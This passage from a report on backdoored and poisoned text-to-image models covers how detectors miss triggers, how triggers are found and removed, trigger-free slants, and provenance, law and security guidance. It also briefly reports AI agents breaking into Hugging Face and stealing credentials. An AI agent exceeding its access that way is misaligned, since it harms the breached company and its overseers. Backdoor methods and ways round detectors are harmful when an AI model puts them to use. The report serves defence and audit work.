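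A backdoor's low success rate also makes detectors hard to assess. Detection studies usually count every prompt with the trigger as a positive case. If the backdoor produces the attacker's object for only half of these prompts, the model may process the other half normally, leaving nothing to detect. This could explain some of the apparent misses for EvilEdit.

Attacks also differ in how much of the user's request they leave intact. In the benchmark's dog-to-cat test, pictures from the Rickrolling attack kept only 5.5% of the other requested details, while EvilEdit kept 85.3%. An attack that wipes out nearly all of the request should be much easier to detect, and an advertiser would have little use for it. High scores on Rickrolling are therefore weak evidence that a detector would find a discreet logo.

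### Most alarms would be false

Most detection tests use about as many triggered prompts as ordinary ones, but in normal use triggered prompts would probably be rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones, and one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger. Out of a million prompts, 100 would contain a trigger, and the detector would catch 95 of them. It would also flag 49,995 of the 999,900 ordinary prompts. Only 95 of the 50,090 flagged prompts, or about 0.2%, would contain a trigger.

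In general, if d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the share of prompts with a trigger, then

share of alarms that are real = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

Even if the detector caught every triggered prompt, only about 0.2% of its alarms would still be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%, and a test with 1,000 ordinary prompts is far too small to measure a rate that low.

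A service that blocked every flagged prompt would therefore refuse one ordinary customer request in 20. It could instead run a slower second check on those prompts. T2IShield's search for the trigger, described below, takes about 39 seconds per prompt on a consumer graphics card, so checking all 50,090 flagged prompts would take one card about 23 days. Generating the million pictures on the same card would take much longer, over 160 days.

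Grouping the alarms by word may help more. If 95 of 100 prompts containing the trigger word raise an alarm, compared with about five of 100 containing an ordinary word, the trigger word stands out. A provider could then test the suspicious words directly. But unusual words could also cause false alarms, and a trigger defined by meaning may not depend on any single word.

The rate of one in 10,000 is only an example. A secret character might appear in one prompt in a billion, whereas "coffee" could appear in far more than one in 10,000.

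### Removing a backdoor

The easiest way to disable a trigger is to change the prompt slightly before the model receives it. A program can replace words with synonyms, change their order or rephrase the sentence. This needs no access to the model and no knowledge of the trigger. For example, converting look-alike characters to the normal alphabet would stop the Cyrillic "o" used in Rickrolling. But Li and colleagues point out that such methods become less effective when the trigger fits naturally into the prompt. Paraphrasing would probably not stop SemBD, because its trigger is the prompt's meaning, which a paraphrase keeps. The backdoor also remains in the model, so the trigger still works if someone uses the model without changing the prompt first.

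Repairing the model usually requires finding the trigger first. T2IShield splits a suspicious prompt in half, generates a picture from each half and keeps the half whose picture still resembles the original. It repeats this until one token is left. The search had an F1 score of 86.4%, but it relies on the trigger working on its own. If the trigger needs two words, such as "president" and "writing", the split can separate them. NDDL instead replaces each word with several words of little meaning, such as "the" or "of", and checks whether the alarm score falls. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it identified every word of a two-word trigger in 98.5% of cases and every word of a whole-sentence trigger in 89.2%.

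A defender who knows the trigger can use a concept editor, a program intended to remove a concept, such as an artist's style, from a model. Wang and colleagues used two concept editors to give the trigger the same effect as an empty prompt. ReFACT edits the text encoder and reduced the attack's success rate from 97% to 1%. UCE edits the cross-attention layers and reduced the rate to 20%, but the repaired model's pictures were hardly more like the normal ones than before. UCE had often removed the attacker's picture without restoring the one the user asked for. ReFACT took about 63 seconds per sample and UCE about five.

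Two newer methods retrain the model to ignore a known trigger. Spatial attention unlearning compares the attention patterns for a prompt with and without the trigger and removes the trigger's influence on the picture. Distillation uses the altered model as its own teacher. The teacher receives the prompt without the trigger, the student receives it with the trigger, and training brings the student's answers closer to the teacher's. Leaving out the part that also matches the attention maps, the objective is roughly

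L = ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c_trigger) − ε̂(z_t, t, c_clean)‖²

where ε̂ is a frozen copy of the altered denoiser. This is almost the same formula that BadT2I uses to plant a backdoor, with the normal prompt in place of the attacker's target. The defender doesn't need a clean copy of the model, because the altered one still behaves normally without the trigger. That is harder to arrange when the trigger is an ordinary word such as "burger", since a prompt without the word no longer asks for a burger.

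Wang and colleagues tried to avoid the search for the trigger. Their repair method, TNC-Detox, starts from one flagged prompt and has a language model write 100 longer versions that keep the original text, and with it the trigger. The altered model draws each version, and so does a reference model that responds normally to the flagged prompt. Training then minimises

L = ‖ε_θ(x_ref,t, t, c) − ε‖² + λ·cos(ε_θ(x_ref,t, t, c), ε_θ(x_bad,t, t, c))

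- x_ref,t and x_bad,t are the reference picture and the altered model's picture after the program has added the noise for step t.
- c is the prompt with the trigger, and ε is the noise added to the reference picture.
- λ sets the weight of the second term.

The first term trains the model to denoise the reference picture correctly despite the trigger. The second increases the difference between its predictions for the two pictures. Training covers only the part of denoising where the detector found jumps, for example the first fifth for BadT2I. It takes about three minutes on one data-centre graphics card.

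The table shows how often triggered prompts still produced the attacker's content on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the average FID on ordinary prompts.

| Repair | BadT2I, one token | BadT2I, sentence | EvilEdit | DreamBooth backdoor | FID, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 46.8% | 92.9% | 42.9 |
| ReFACT | 0.5% | 74.5% | 37.3% | 81.7% | 43.0 |
| UCE | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 91.4% | 90.2 |
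| TNC-Detox | 0% | 0% | 4% | 2% | 42.4 |

TNC-Detox removed the backdoors most reliably, but it made ordinary pictures worse for three of the four attacks. For EvilEdit, the FID rose from 36.3 to 44.4. The average FID fell only because the DreamBooth backdoor had badly damaged the model, and the repair lowered that model's FID from 54.8 to 35.1.

The reference model in these tests was the clean Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model the attackers had started from. A user who has the clean original could go back to it, so the repair makes more sense for a company that has since fine-tuned the altered model on its own data and wants to keep the result. Someone also has to confirm that the flagged prompt contains a trigger, which would be true of about one alarm in 500 in the example above.

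### Hidden behaviour without a trigger

The detectors above compare the model's behaviour on each prompt with its behaviour on clean prompts, which fails when the manipulation affects the clean prompts as well. If a model occasionally adds a logo to any picture, or gives every picture a gloomy mood, the detector learns this as normal. Removal methods that start from a trigger or a flagged prompt also fail, because there is neither.

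Poisoned synthetic data causes a similar problem, because a request for a golf ball is an ordinary prompt even if the generator hides a pattern in every golf ball it draws. The biases tied to two words, such as the bald president, do have a trigger in the prompt, so these detectors might find them. However, none of the three comparisons above included them.

Alternatively, testers can examine many pictures together and look for something that recurs although no prompt asked for it. To find a hidden logo, a tester could generate pictures of unrelated subjects, cut them into small patches and group similar patches with a recognition network. A group containing the same symbol on a mug, a backpack and a shop window deserves a closer look. If the logo appears in 10.5% of pictures, as in the Silent Branding experiment, a set of 50 has a 97% chance of including at least two pictures with the logo.

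The program has to do the first search, because people easily overlook blended logos. It will also find plenty of harmless repetition, such as eyes, bricks and the letters on shop signs, so a person has to sort the groups. The tester doesn't need access to the model or a list of brands, but a comparison with another model helps distinguish a planted logo from a famous one that many models draw.

Averaging can reveal a faint pattern that always appears in the same place. If a pixel's brightness varies from scan to scan with standard deviation σ, the average of n scans varies only by σ/√n. A fixed pattern of strength a doesn't shrink, so it stands out at three standard deviations when

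n > 9σ² / a²

With σ = 50 brightness levels and a pattern of one level, n is 22,500. A team with 100,000 synthetic X-rays could run this test in an afternoon. It would have to compare the result with averages from real scans or another generator, which can also differ for reasons unrelated to manipulation, such as how the patients stood. The test would miss patterns whose position changes from image to image. It would also miss wrong labels, because they add no shared pattern to the images.

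A slant has no fixed shape to search for. It requires counting a trait over many pictures, as in the 20-picture audit for schools.

### What a buyer of a hosted model can test

A customer of a hosted service sees only its own prompts and the finished pictures, so it can't repair the model, and UFID is the only detector above that it can use. UFID works poorly on newer designs. In tests by Li and colleagues, it classified 42.2% of prompts correctly on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 52.5% on PixArt-α, no better than chance.

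The buyer has an advantage over an outside auditor because it knows what it will use the model for. An advertising agency can take 30 prompts from past campaigns, generate ten pictures for each and search them for brands and repeated symbols. If none of the 300 pictures contains an unrequested brand, the true rate for this kind of work is probably below 1%, since a 1% rate would produce this result only about 5% of the time. An agency that makes 400 pictures per product could still receive a few with an unrequested logo, so it should keep checking finished work.

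This test would not find a secret character that triggers a backdoor when typed in a prompt. That matters little to an agency whose staff never type the character, but a company that passes the public's prompts to the model needs to check the pictures its users receive.

If a prompt for coffee often produces one brand, the buyer can replace "coffee" with "tea" or "espresso", change the scene, and send the same prompts to a rival service. These comparisons show which words trigger the brand and whether the preference is unique to one provider, but they don't show whether anyone planted it. The buyer should save the pictures and repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model. Repeating it from a second account and another location would help expose behaviour that the provider switches on only for some customers.

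Some services rewrite the user's prompt and return the new version, as DALL-E 3 did. A quick search of the returned text for brand names could reveal a crude placement, but a provider that wanted to hide the placement could leave it out of that text.

A large customer could also ask for noise logs in its contract and have an auditor check them with TNC-Detect. The provider would supply both the logs and the clean examples that define normal behaviour, so this protects against a provider that unknowingly uses an altered model, but not against one willing to falsify its records. A service whose generator doesn't use diffusion would have no such logs.

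## Training integrity, provenance records and trust in generated images

Tests of a finished model can miss a hidden change, so a careful buyer also wants to know how the developer made the model and who has handled it since. A model has training integrity if its developer produced it from the stated data by the stated process and nobody has altered it afterwards. As a formula,

M = Train(D, P, r)

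where D is the stated dataset, P the code and settings, and r the random numbers used in training. The model has integrity if the file in use is exactly this M. The definition doesn't require D to be a good dataset.

Someone can poison the training data, interfere with the training run, alter the model file, replace it on the host, add words to the prompt or edit the finished picture. Each common safeguard covers only some of these.

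| Safeguard | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset hash: a fingerprint of each training file | The file is identical to the one the maintainer fingerprinted | Whether that file was already poisoned, and whether the developer trained on it |
| Model signature: a cryptographic seal on the model file | The holder of a certain key signed exactly this file | Whether the signer was honest and knew what the model had learned |
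| Bill of materials: a list of datasets, base models and adapters | What its author declared | Whether the list is true and complete |
| Attested training: a report signed by the computer's own hardware | Certain code ran on certain data and produced this file | Whether the data or code was malicious, and whether the hardware is secure |
| Repeatable training: a second run that gives the same result | The stated data and process do produce this file | Whether the stated data was poisoned |
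| Independent audit | What the auditor found in the material examined | Everything the auditor did not examine, and later changes |
| C2PA Content Credential: a signed record attached to a picture | The signer made certain statements about exactly this picture | Whether the statements are true, and whether anyone manipulated the model |
| Invisible watermark: a faint pattern in the pixels | The picture very probably passed through a generator that adds this pattern | Which prompt and model version produced it, and whether anyone manipulated the model |

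### From the data to the model file

A hash can reveal changes only in the data it covers. In the Pepsi experiment by Chang and colleagues, the photographs were genuine and only the captions had changed, so hashes of the photographs alone would have matched. A maintainer should therefore hash each picture together with its caption.

A developer can also commit to a whole dataset with one short number. A program hashes the files, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. For the 408 million image-text pairs in LAION-400M, this takes about 29 rounds. If the developer publishes the final hash before training, it can later prove that a picture is in the dataset by revealing about 29 other hashes, less than a kilobyte of data. This doesn't show that the developer trained the model on that dataset, or that it used no other data.

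Attested training can link a finished model to the code and data used to train it. Some processors have a protected area that calculates hashes of the code and data loaded into it, runs the code, and signs a report with a key from the chip's manufacturer. If the report also contains a hash of the finished model, a buyer can compare it with the file it received. The buyer then has to trust the chip. In 2025 an attack called TEE.fail extracted such keys from Intel server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack required physical access to the machine, which would be hard for an outsider to get, but a dishonest developer who owns the machine already has it.

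Repeating the training needs no special chip, but two untampered runs can differ slightly. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice still gives 100, while adding the two small numbers first and then 100 gives 101. Graphics processors perform many additions at once, in an order that can vary. Developers can keep the order fixed, but this slows training somewhat.

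Repeating the full training also takes a lot of computation; the developers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 reported about 150,000 hours of processor time. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed that the developer save intermediate versions of the model, so that a verifier can repeat only some stretches of the training and check whether the results are close enough to the saved versions. If a verifier repeats 100 of 1,000 stretches, chosen at random, the chance of including at least one of ten tampered stretches is about 65%, but the chance falls to 10% if only one was tampered with. One stretch would be enough for EvilEdit, which plants a backdoor in a second. Later researchers also found ways to forge such records.

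Repeating the whole training run is practical for an adapter. In the PoisonLoRA experiments, an ordinary adapter took about five minutes to train, so if an author shares the pictures, settings and random numbers, anyone can check the file by repeating the run. Few artists would want to publish their training pictures, but they could show them to a platform in confidence.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in a classifier so well that finding it would require breaking standard cryptography. For one type of model, this holds even if an auditor can read every parameter. The proof covers classifiers, not image generators, but it is a reason to audit the training process as well as the finished model.

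A bill of materials is the weakest evidence in the table because its author can leave something out. But if an investigator finds that a popular adapter has been altered, a platform with accurate bills of materials can find every merged model that contains it. Without them, the platform has to rely on the tests described earlier, which raise many false alarms.

A signature helps most when someone imitates a known publisher. Hive Security reports that a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter appeared on Hugging Face on 7 May 2026 with a description copied word for word from an OpenAI release. It topped the site's trending list within 18 hours and recorded more than 244,000 downloads. The repository contained ordinary malware that stole information from Windows computers, not a manipulated model, but the same disguise would work for an altered image model. A signature would have protected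 only users who checked that it belonged to OpenAI, since the impostor could have validly signed its own files.

### The host, and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which made the risk of someone replacing a file on the host less theoretical. Public findings so far indicate that the agents did not alter any hosted models or datasets.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are applications that run on the site). It made a stronger claim about the company's own software, which the company had verified as clean. Hugging Face's later forensic report found that customers' models, datasets, Spaces and packages were unaffected, according to Business Standard's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face and kept exploring*.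 The only customer content the AI agents accessed was a set of solutions to a security test, stored in five datasets.

OpenAI published its own account in August. Axios' summary, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), mentions stolen credentials, internal data and four downloaded code repositories, but no altered models.

Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face also found no unauthorised changes to its released software and no database writes from the machines it examined. He rightly adds that this doesn't prove the intruders lacked write access. The findings are fairly reassuring, but they come mainly from the company whose files are in question, and searching logs establishes less than comparing the files themselves.

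A user who recorded a model file's hash before July can check whether the file has changed by comparing that hash with the hash of today's file. A hash on the host's own page is less useful, because an intruder who can replace the file may be able to replace the hash too. A publisher's signature avoids this problem as long as the publisher keeps the signing key somewhere other than the host.

These investigations concerned intruders, whose tampering would not include a backdoor that an uploader planted before publishing a model. Hugging Face did not claim to have searched for such backdoors.

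### The prompt, the picture and the label

Prompt handling has no widely used safeguard of its own. A provider can run a signed, faithfully trained model and still add "Brand X" to every request for an image of coffee. Showing users the rewritten prompt, as DALL-E 3 did, helps only if the provider is honest. An attested service, in which the hardware also reports which code handles the prompt, would provide stronger evidence.

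Content Credentials are one of two kinds of label that can record a picture's origin after a model generates it. They follow a standard by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The provider's software writes a record containing a hash of the picture and statements about it, such as that a generative model created it, and the provider signs the record. A viewer's program then recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks up the signer in a list of trusted certificates. An editing program that supports the standard can add a new signed entry for each change.

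A picture can easily lose its provenance record. A screenshot doesn't copy the record, and many websites delete it when someone uploads a picture. A missing record is therefore not evidence that a picture is a photograph, or that someone has tampered with it.

An invisible watermark usually survives a screenshot because it is part of the picture. Some watermarks encode a series of bits, and the detector counts how many match the provider's code. If the code has 48 bits and the detector requires at least 40 matches, the chance that an unmarked picture passes is

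P = Σ C(48, k) / 2⁴⁸ for k = 40 to 48 ≈ 0.0000017

assuming that each bit of an unmarked picture matches half the time. That is one picture in about 600,000, so a platform that checks a billion photographs would still wrongly identify around 1,700 as generated. Removal is the bigger problem. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2024), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues added noise to marked pictures and had a generator reconstruct them, which removed the watermarks and kept the pictures much the same. Someone can also obtain a genuine watermark for a real photograph by asking the provider's model to make a trivial edit.

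A watermark is technically similar to trigger-free manipulation, since both put a hidden pattern into every picture. But the provider announces the watermark and doesn't intend it to influence anyone. An auditor who averages thousands of pictures to look for a planted pattern may find the watermark instead, so the provider should tell the auditor about it.

### A true label on a compromised picture

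Suppose a provider built a hosted service on an open-weight model, unaware that someone had altered the model's text encoder to turn "coffee" into Brand X coffee. An advertising agency asks the service for "a cup of coffee on a desk".

1. The altered encoder passes on the meaning of "Brand X coffee", and the denoiser draws a Brand X cup.
2. The provider's software adds its watermark and a Content Credential stating that its AI service generated the picture that day.
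3. The provider signs the credential.
4. The agency checks the picture. The hash matches, the signature is valid, the certificate is on the trusted list and the detector finds the watermark.

Every statement in the credential is true. The picture came from that service, and nobody has changed it since the provider signed it. But the picture advertises a brand that neither the agency nor its client chose. The manipulation happened before the provider signed the picture, and the credential protects only against later changes.

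If the credential also included a hash of the model file, then once someone had discovered the backdoor, the agency could search its archive for pictures with that hash and check only those, instead of every picture it had ever bought from the service. The hash would not expose the backdoor itself, because an altered file has a valid hash too.

A research team that trains diagnostic software could have a similar problem, because a credential that correctly describes an X-ray as synthetic doesn't show whether "no finding" is the right diagnosis for it. A viewer who sees a tick next to "verified" may easily take it as a judgement on the picture's content.

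### The argument for training integrity

The case for saying that trust in generated images depends on training integrity can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. A prompt leaves many features of a picture open, and people rely on some of these features without checking them.
2. The model and the software around it decide those features.
3. Someone who controls the data, the model file or the prompt handling can slant them while each picture still looks normal.
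4. The finished pictures often don't reveal that this has happened.
5. People therefore have good grounds for relying on the unchecked features only if they have evidence of how the developer made the model and who has handled it since.

How much people rely on unchecked features depends on the picture. A border of leaves on a school newsletter gives readers little to rely on, but a pupil may take the appearance of a foreign street on a geography slide as fact. Because of how these systems work, the model and its software determine what the prompt leaves open, apart from the effect of random noise, which varies the picture from run to run but does not favour any brand.

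The experiments in this report show that an attacker can slant the pictures that open-weight diffusion models produce, often cheaply. That the same is true of hosted image models remains an inference. Work on other systems suggests that attacks on them can be cheap too. Digital Trends reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, needed ten training examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make an open-weight coding model write code with a serious security flaw.

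The weakest premise is that the change often can't be seen in the pictures, because this depends on how many pictures someone examines and whether they know what to look for. An advertiser who only needs pictures of coffee cups can learn a great deal from examining 300 of them, but a provider that serves the public can't test everything people will type. The conclusion is therefore much stronger for general-purpose services, shared base models and synthetic training data than for a few pictures with a narrow use. It also requires evidence, not certainty, so a buyer may reasonably accept less evidence for a newsletter than for a diagnostic system.

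### Whether human review is enough

Many organisations would say that a person approves every picture before publication. This review works well for faults that are visible in a single picture, whatever their cause, such as a heart with three chambers, an offensive symbol or a competitor's logo in the foreground. A hospital that publishes five illustrations a year and has a clinician examine each one therefore gains little from a signed training record.

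A slant exists only across many pictures, but each reviewer judges only one. In the experiment by Naseh and colleagues, the altered model drew a woman for "professor" about four times as often as the clean one, so seeing one picture of a female professor multiplies the odds of tampering by about four. A reviewer who thought beforehand that there was a 1% chance of manipulation should now put it at about 4%. That is too low to justify rejecting a picture that has nothing wrong with it, so the reviewer should approve it. If a hundred reviewers each judged one picture this way, they could together approve a slanted set even though every individual decision was right.

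Organisations can look for signs of manipulation by saving the images they approve and reviewing them as a set every few months. Such a review would catch a repeated logo or an obvious imbalance, but nobody can count every trait. It also can't detect a bias spread across many customers who each use only a few images. The provider sees more of the output than any one customer, so it is better placed to look for such patterns if it chooses to.

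Review also doesn't help when there are too many pictures, as with the 565,154 synthetic X-rays made by Moroianu and colleagues. It can fail even with a small number, as it did with the blended logos in the *Silent Branding Attack* study.

### Whether tests, contracts and liability are enough

People rely on many products without knowing how the manufacturer made them. A buyer of paint may test a sample, demand a guarantee and sue if the paint peels, and a buyer of an image model could do the same. A test measures what the buyer cares about and finds ordinary errors as well as planted ones. A guarantee requires no technical knowledge from the buyer. This approach also lets a hosted provider keep its training data confidential, which it may have good reasons to do.

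The value of a successful test depends on how likely it was to find the manipulation. If p is the probability of manipulation before the test, d is the share of manipulated models that the test would expose, and the test raises no false alarms, then the probability after the model passes is

p_after = p(1 − d) / (1 − p·d)

If the probability that a model has been manipulated is p = 1%, passing a test that detects 90% of manipulated models (d = 0.9) lowers it to about 0.1%. Passing a test that detects half of them lowers it only to 0.5%. If the manipulation depends on a secret trigger that appears in none of the test prompts, d = 0 and passing leaves the probability at 1%.

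Liability works differently. It gives the provider a reason to behave well even where the buyer can't test. For a provider who acts deliberately, it deters manipulation only if

q·F > G

where q is the probability that someone proves the manipulation, F is the total penalty and G is the profit from it. If a secret placement earns $1 million and the penalty is $10 million, q has to be above 10%. An investigator who has only pictures will find it hard to prove that someone planted a bias on purpose, so q may well be lower. Signed training records and logs would raise q, which means that liability depends partly on the knowledge it is supposed to replace.

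Contracts also offer limited protection when a provider unknowingly uses an altered model. The provider may pay the compensation it promised, but that promise doesn't stop the images from reaching the public. Adapters published anonymously come with no such promise. For patients, compensation for a missed diagnosis is a poor substitute for preventing the error.

This objection therefore holds where the use is narrow, the harm is visible and a solvent company takes responsibility for the product, as is probably the case in much ordinary advertising. Elsewhere, tests and contracts work best with evidence about training, which a customer can most realistically get through a contract.

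### A faithful model can still be wrong

Training integrity guarantees only that a model is what its developer described. Even if every hash matched and every training step were repeatable, the model would still learn the errors and imbalances in its data. The faults described earlier in unmanipulated models would therefore remain, such as depicting software developers as men, showing skin cancer only on white skin and, in DALL-E 3's case, drawing mostly malformed hearts.

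If a developer openly states that a model favors certain brands or filters out certain subjects, the model has integrity because it matches its description, although a buyer may have good reasons not to use it. Conversely, a model with no records may be harmless and produce excellent images.

Integrity evidence is also useful when something goes wrong. An editor might find that 90% of the doctors in a model's images are men. If the training run is verifiable, the editor or an auditor can look for the cause in the stated data, and the developer can correct the data and retrain. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the bias was inherited from the data or planted, and retraining on corrected data may not help. Quality tests show problems in the images, while integrity checks show whether the model was trained as stated, so a hospital or school needs both for any important use.

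### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or have one developed and offer it under their own name, from deployers, who use one professionally. Most advertising agencies, schools, hospitals and studios are deployers. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* notes that the transparency duties apply to systems rather than models, so they also cover companies that build products on somebody else's model. An agency that offers clients an image generator under its own name could therefore become a provider.

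The Act's dates changed shortly before its transparency rules took effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The position in October 2026 is as follows:

| Duty | Whom it reaches | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable marks on generated images, Article 50(2) | Providers of generative systems | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before 2 August |
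| Disclosure of deepfakes, Article 50(4) | Deployers, including agencies, schools, hospitals and studios | 2 August 2026 |
| Protection against data and model poisoning, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as marking exams; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| Public summary of training content, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for older models |

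According to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me*, the Omnibus extended the deadline for only one transparency duty, marking the output of existing systems. Pictures generated before 2 August 2026 need no label. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation.

Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the marking rules. The European Commission published the code on 10 June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). According to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed that it is adequate. Providers don't have to mark the output of systems that only assist with standard editing. Open-source systems have no general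 exemption from Article 50, although anyone who runs one can usually switch off the software that adds the mark.

The EU AI Act's duty to disclose deepfakes covers pictures of existing objects, places, entities and events that would falsely appear authentic, as well as the real, identifiable people described in Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the creator economy*. An agency that generates a realistic picture of a real hotel may therefore have to disclose this, as may a school that publishes an invented photograph of a historical event. A hospital's line drawing of an inhaler would not count as a deepfake. If a film is evidently artistic or fictional, the studio still has to disclose any deepfake, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

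These transparency rules would not have exposed the Brand X cup, because Article 50(2) only requires the provider to mark the picture, which it did correctly.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and pre-trained components. But an ordinary image generator isn't high-risk just because a school or agency uses it. The maker of diagnostic software will have to consider whether poisoned synthetic scans could affect its product, and also follow the medical device rules. A hospital that buys the software will have to follow its instructions and monitor how it works, but won't have to inspect how the maker trained it. If the hospital develops the software itself, it may take on the maker's duties.

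The requirement to publish a summary of training content applies to some image models, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines classify large text-to-image models as general-purpose. A studio can learn from the summary which broad sources a developer reports using. The summary doesn't list every picture, and it is no stronger as proof than a bill of materials.

### American security guidance

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publish guidance on these attacks. It is voluntary for private companies unless a contract or another rule makes it binding.

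In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (March 2025), NIST classifies poisoning and backdoor attacks and warns that the available defences have limits. Its earlier guidance on secure software development for generative AI (July 2024) recommends that developers check training data for signs of poisoning and protect the finished model against changes. A preliminary NIST draft from December 2025 applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (November 2024) treats watermarks and provenance records as partial solutions that work better together.

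CISA's most relevant document is *AI Data Security* (May 2025), which it published with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends that organisations record where their data came from, verify it with hashes and digitally sign later changes. It also covers the attack that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated, in which an attacker buys expired domains, and recommends checking hashes when downloading a dataset exposed to this attack.

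Most of this advice concerns organisations that train, fine-tune or run models. A hospital that fine-tunes a generator on its own scans can apply it directly, as can a studio that trains adapters. A school or agency that uses a hosted service can't hash data it never sees, but it can ask for a contract that has the provider share the results. Useful terms would include a fixed identifier for each model version, notice before the provider changes the model, access to the text the model actually received, and a duty to report any manipulation the provider discovers. A large advertiser could probably negotiate these terms itself, but a single school would need a regional authority or a purchasing group to do it.
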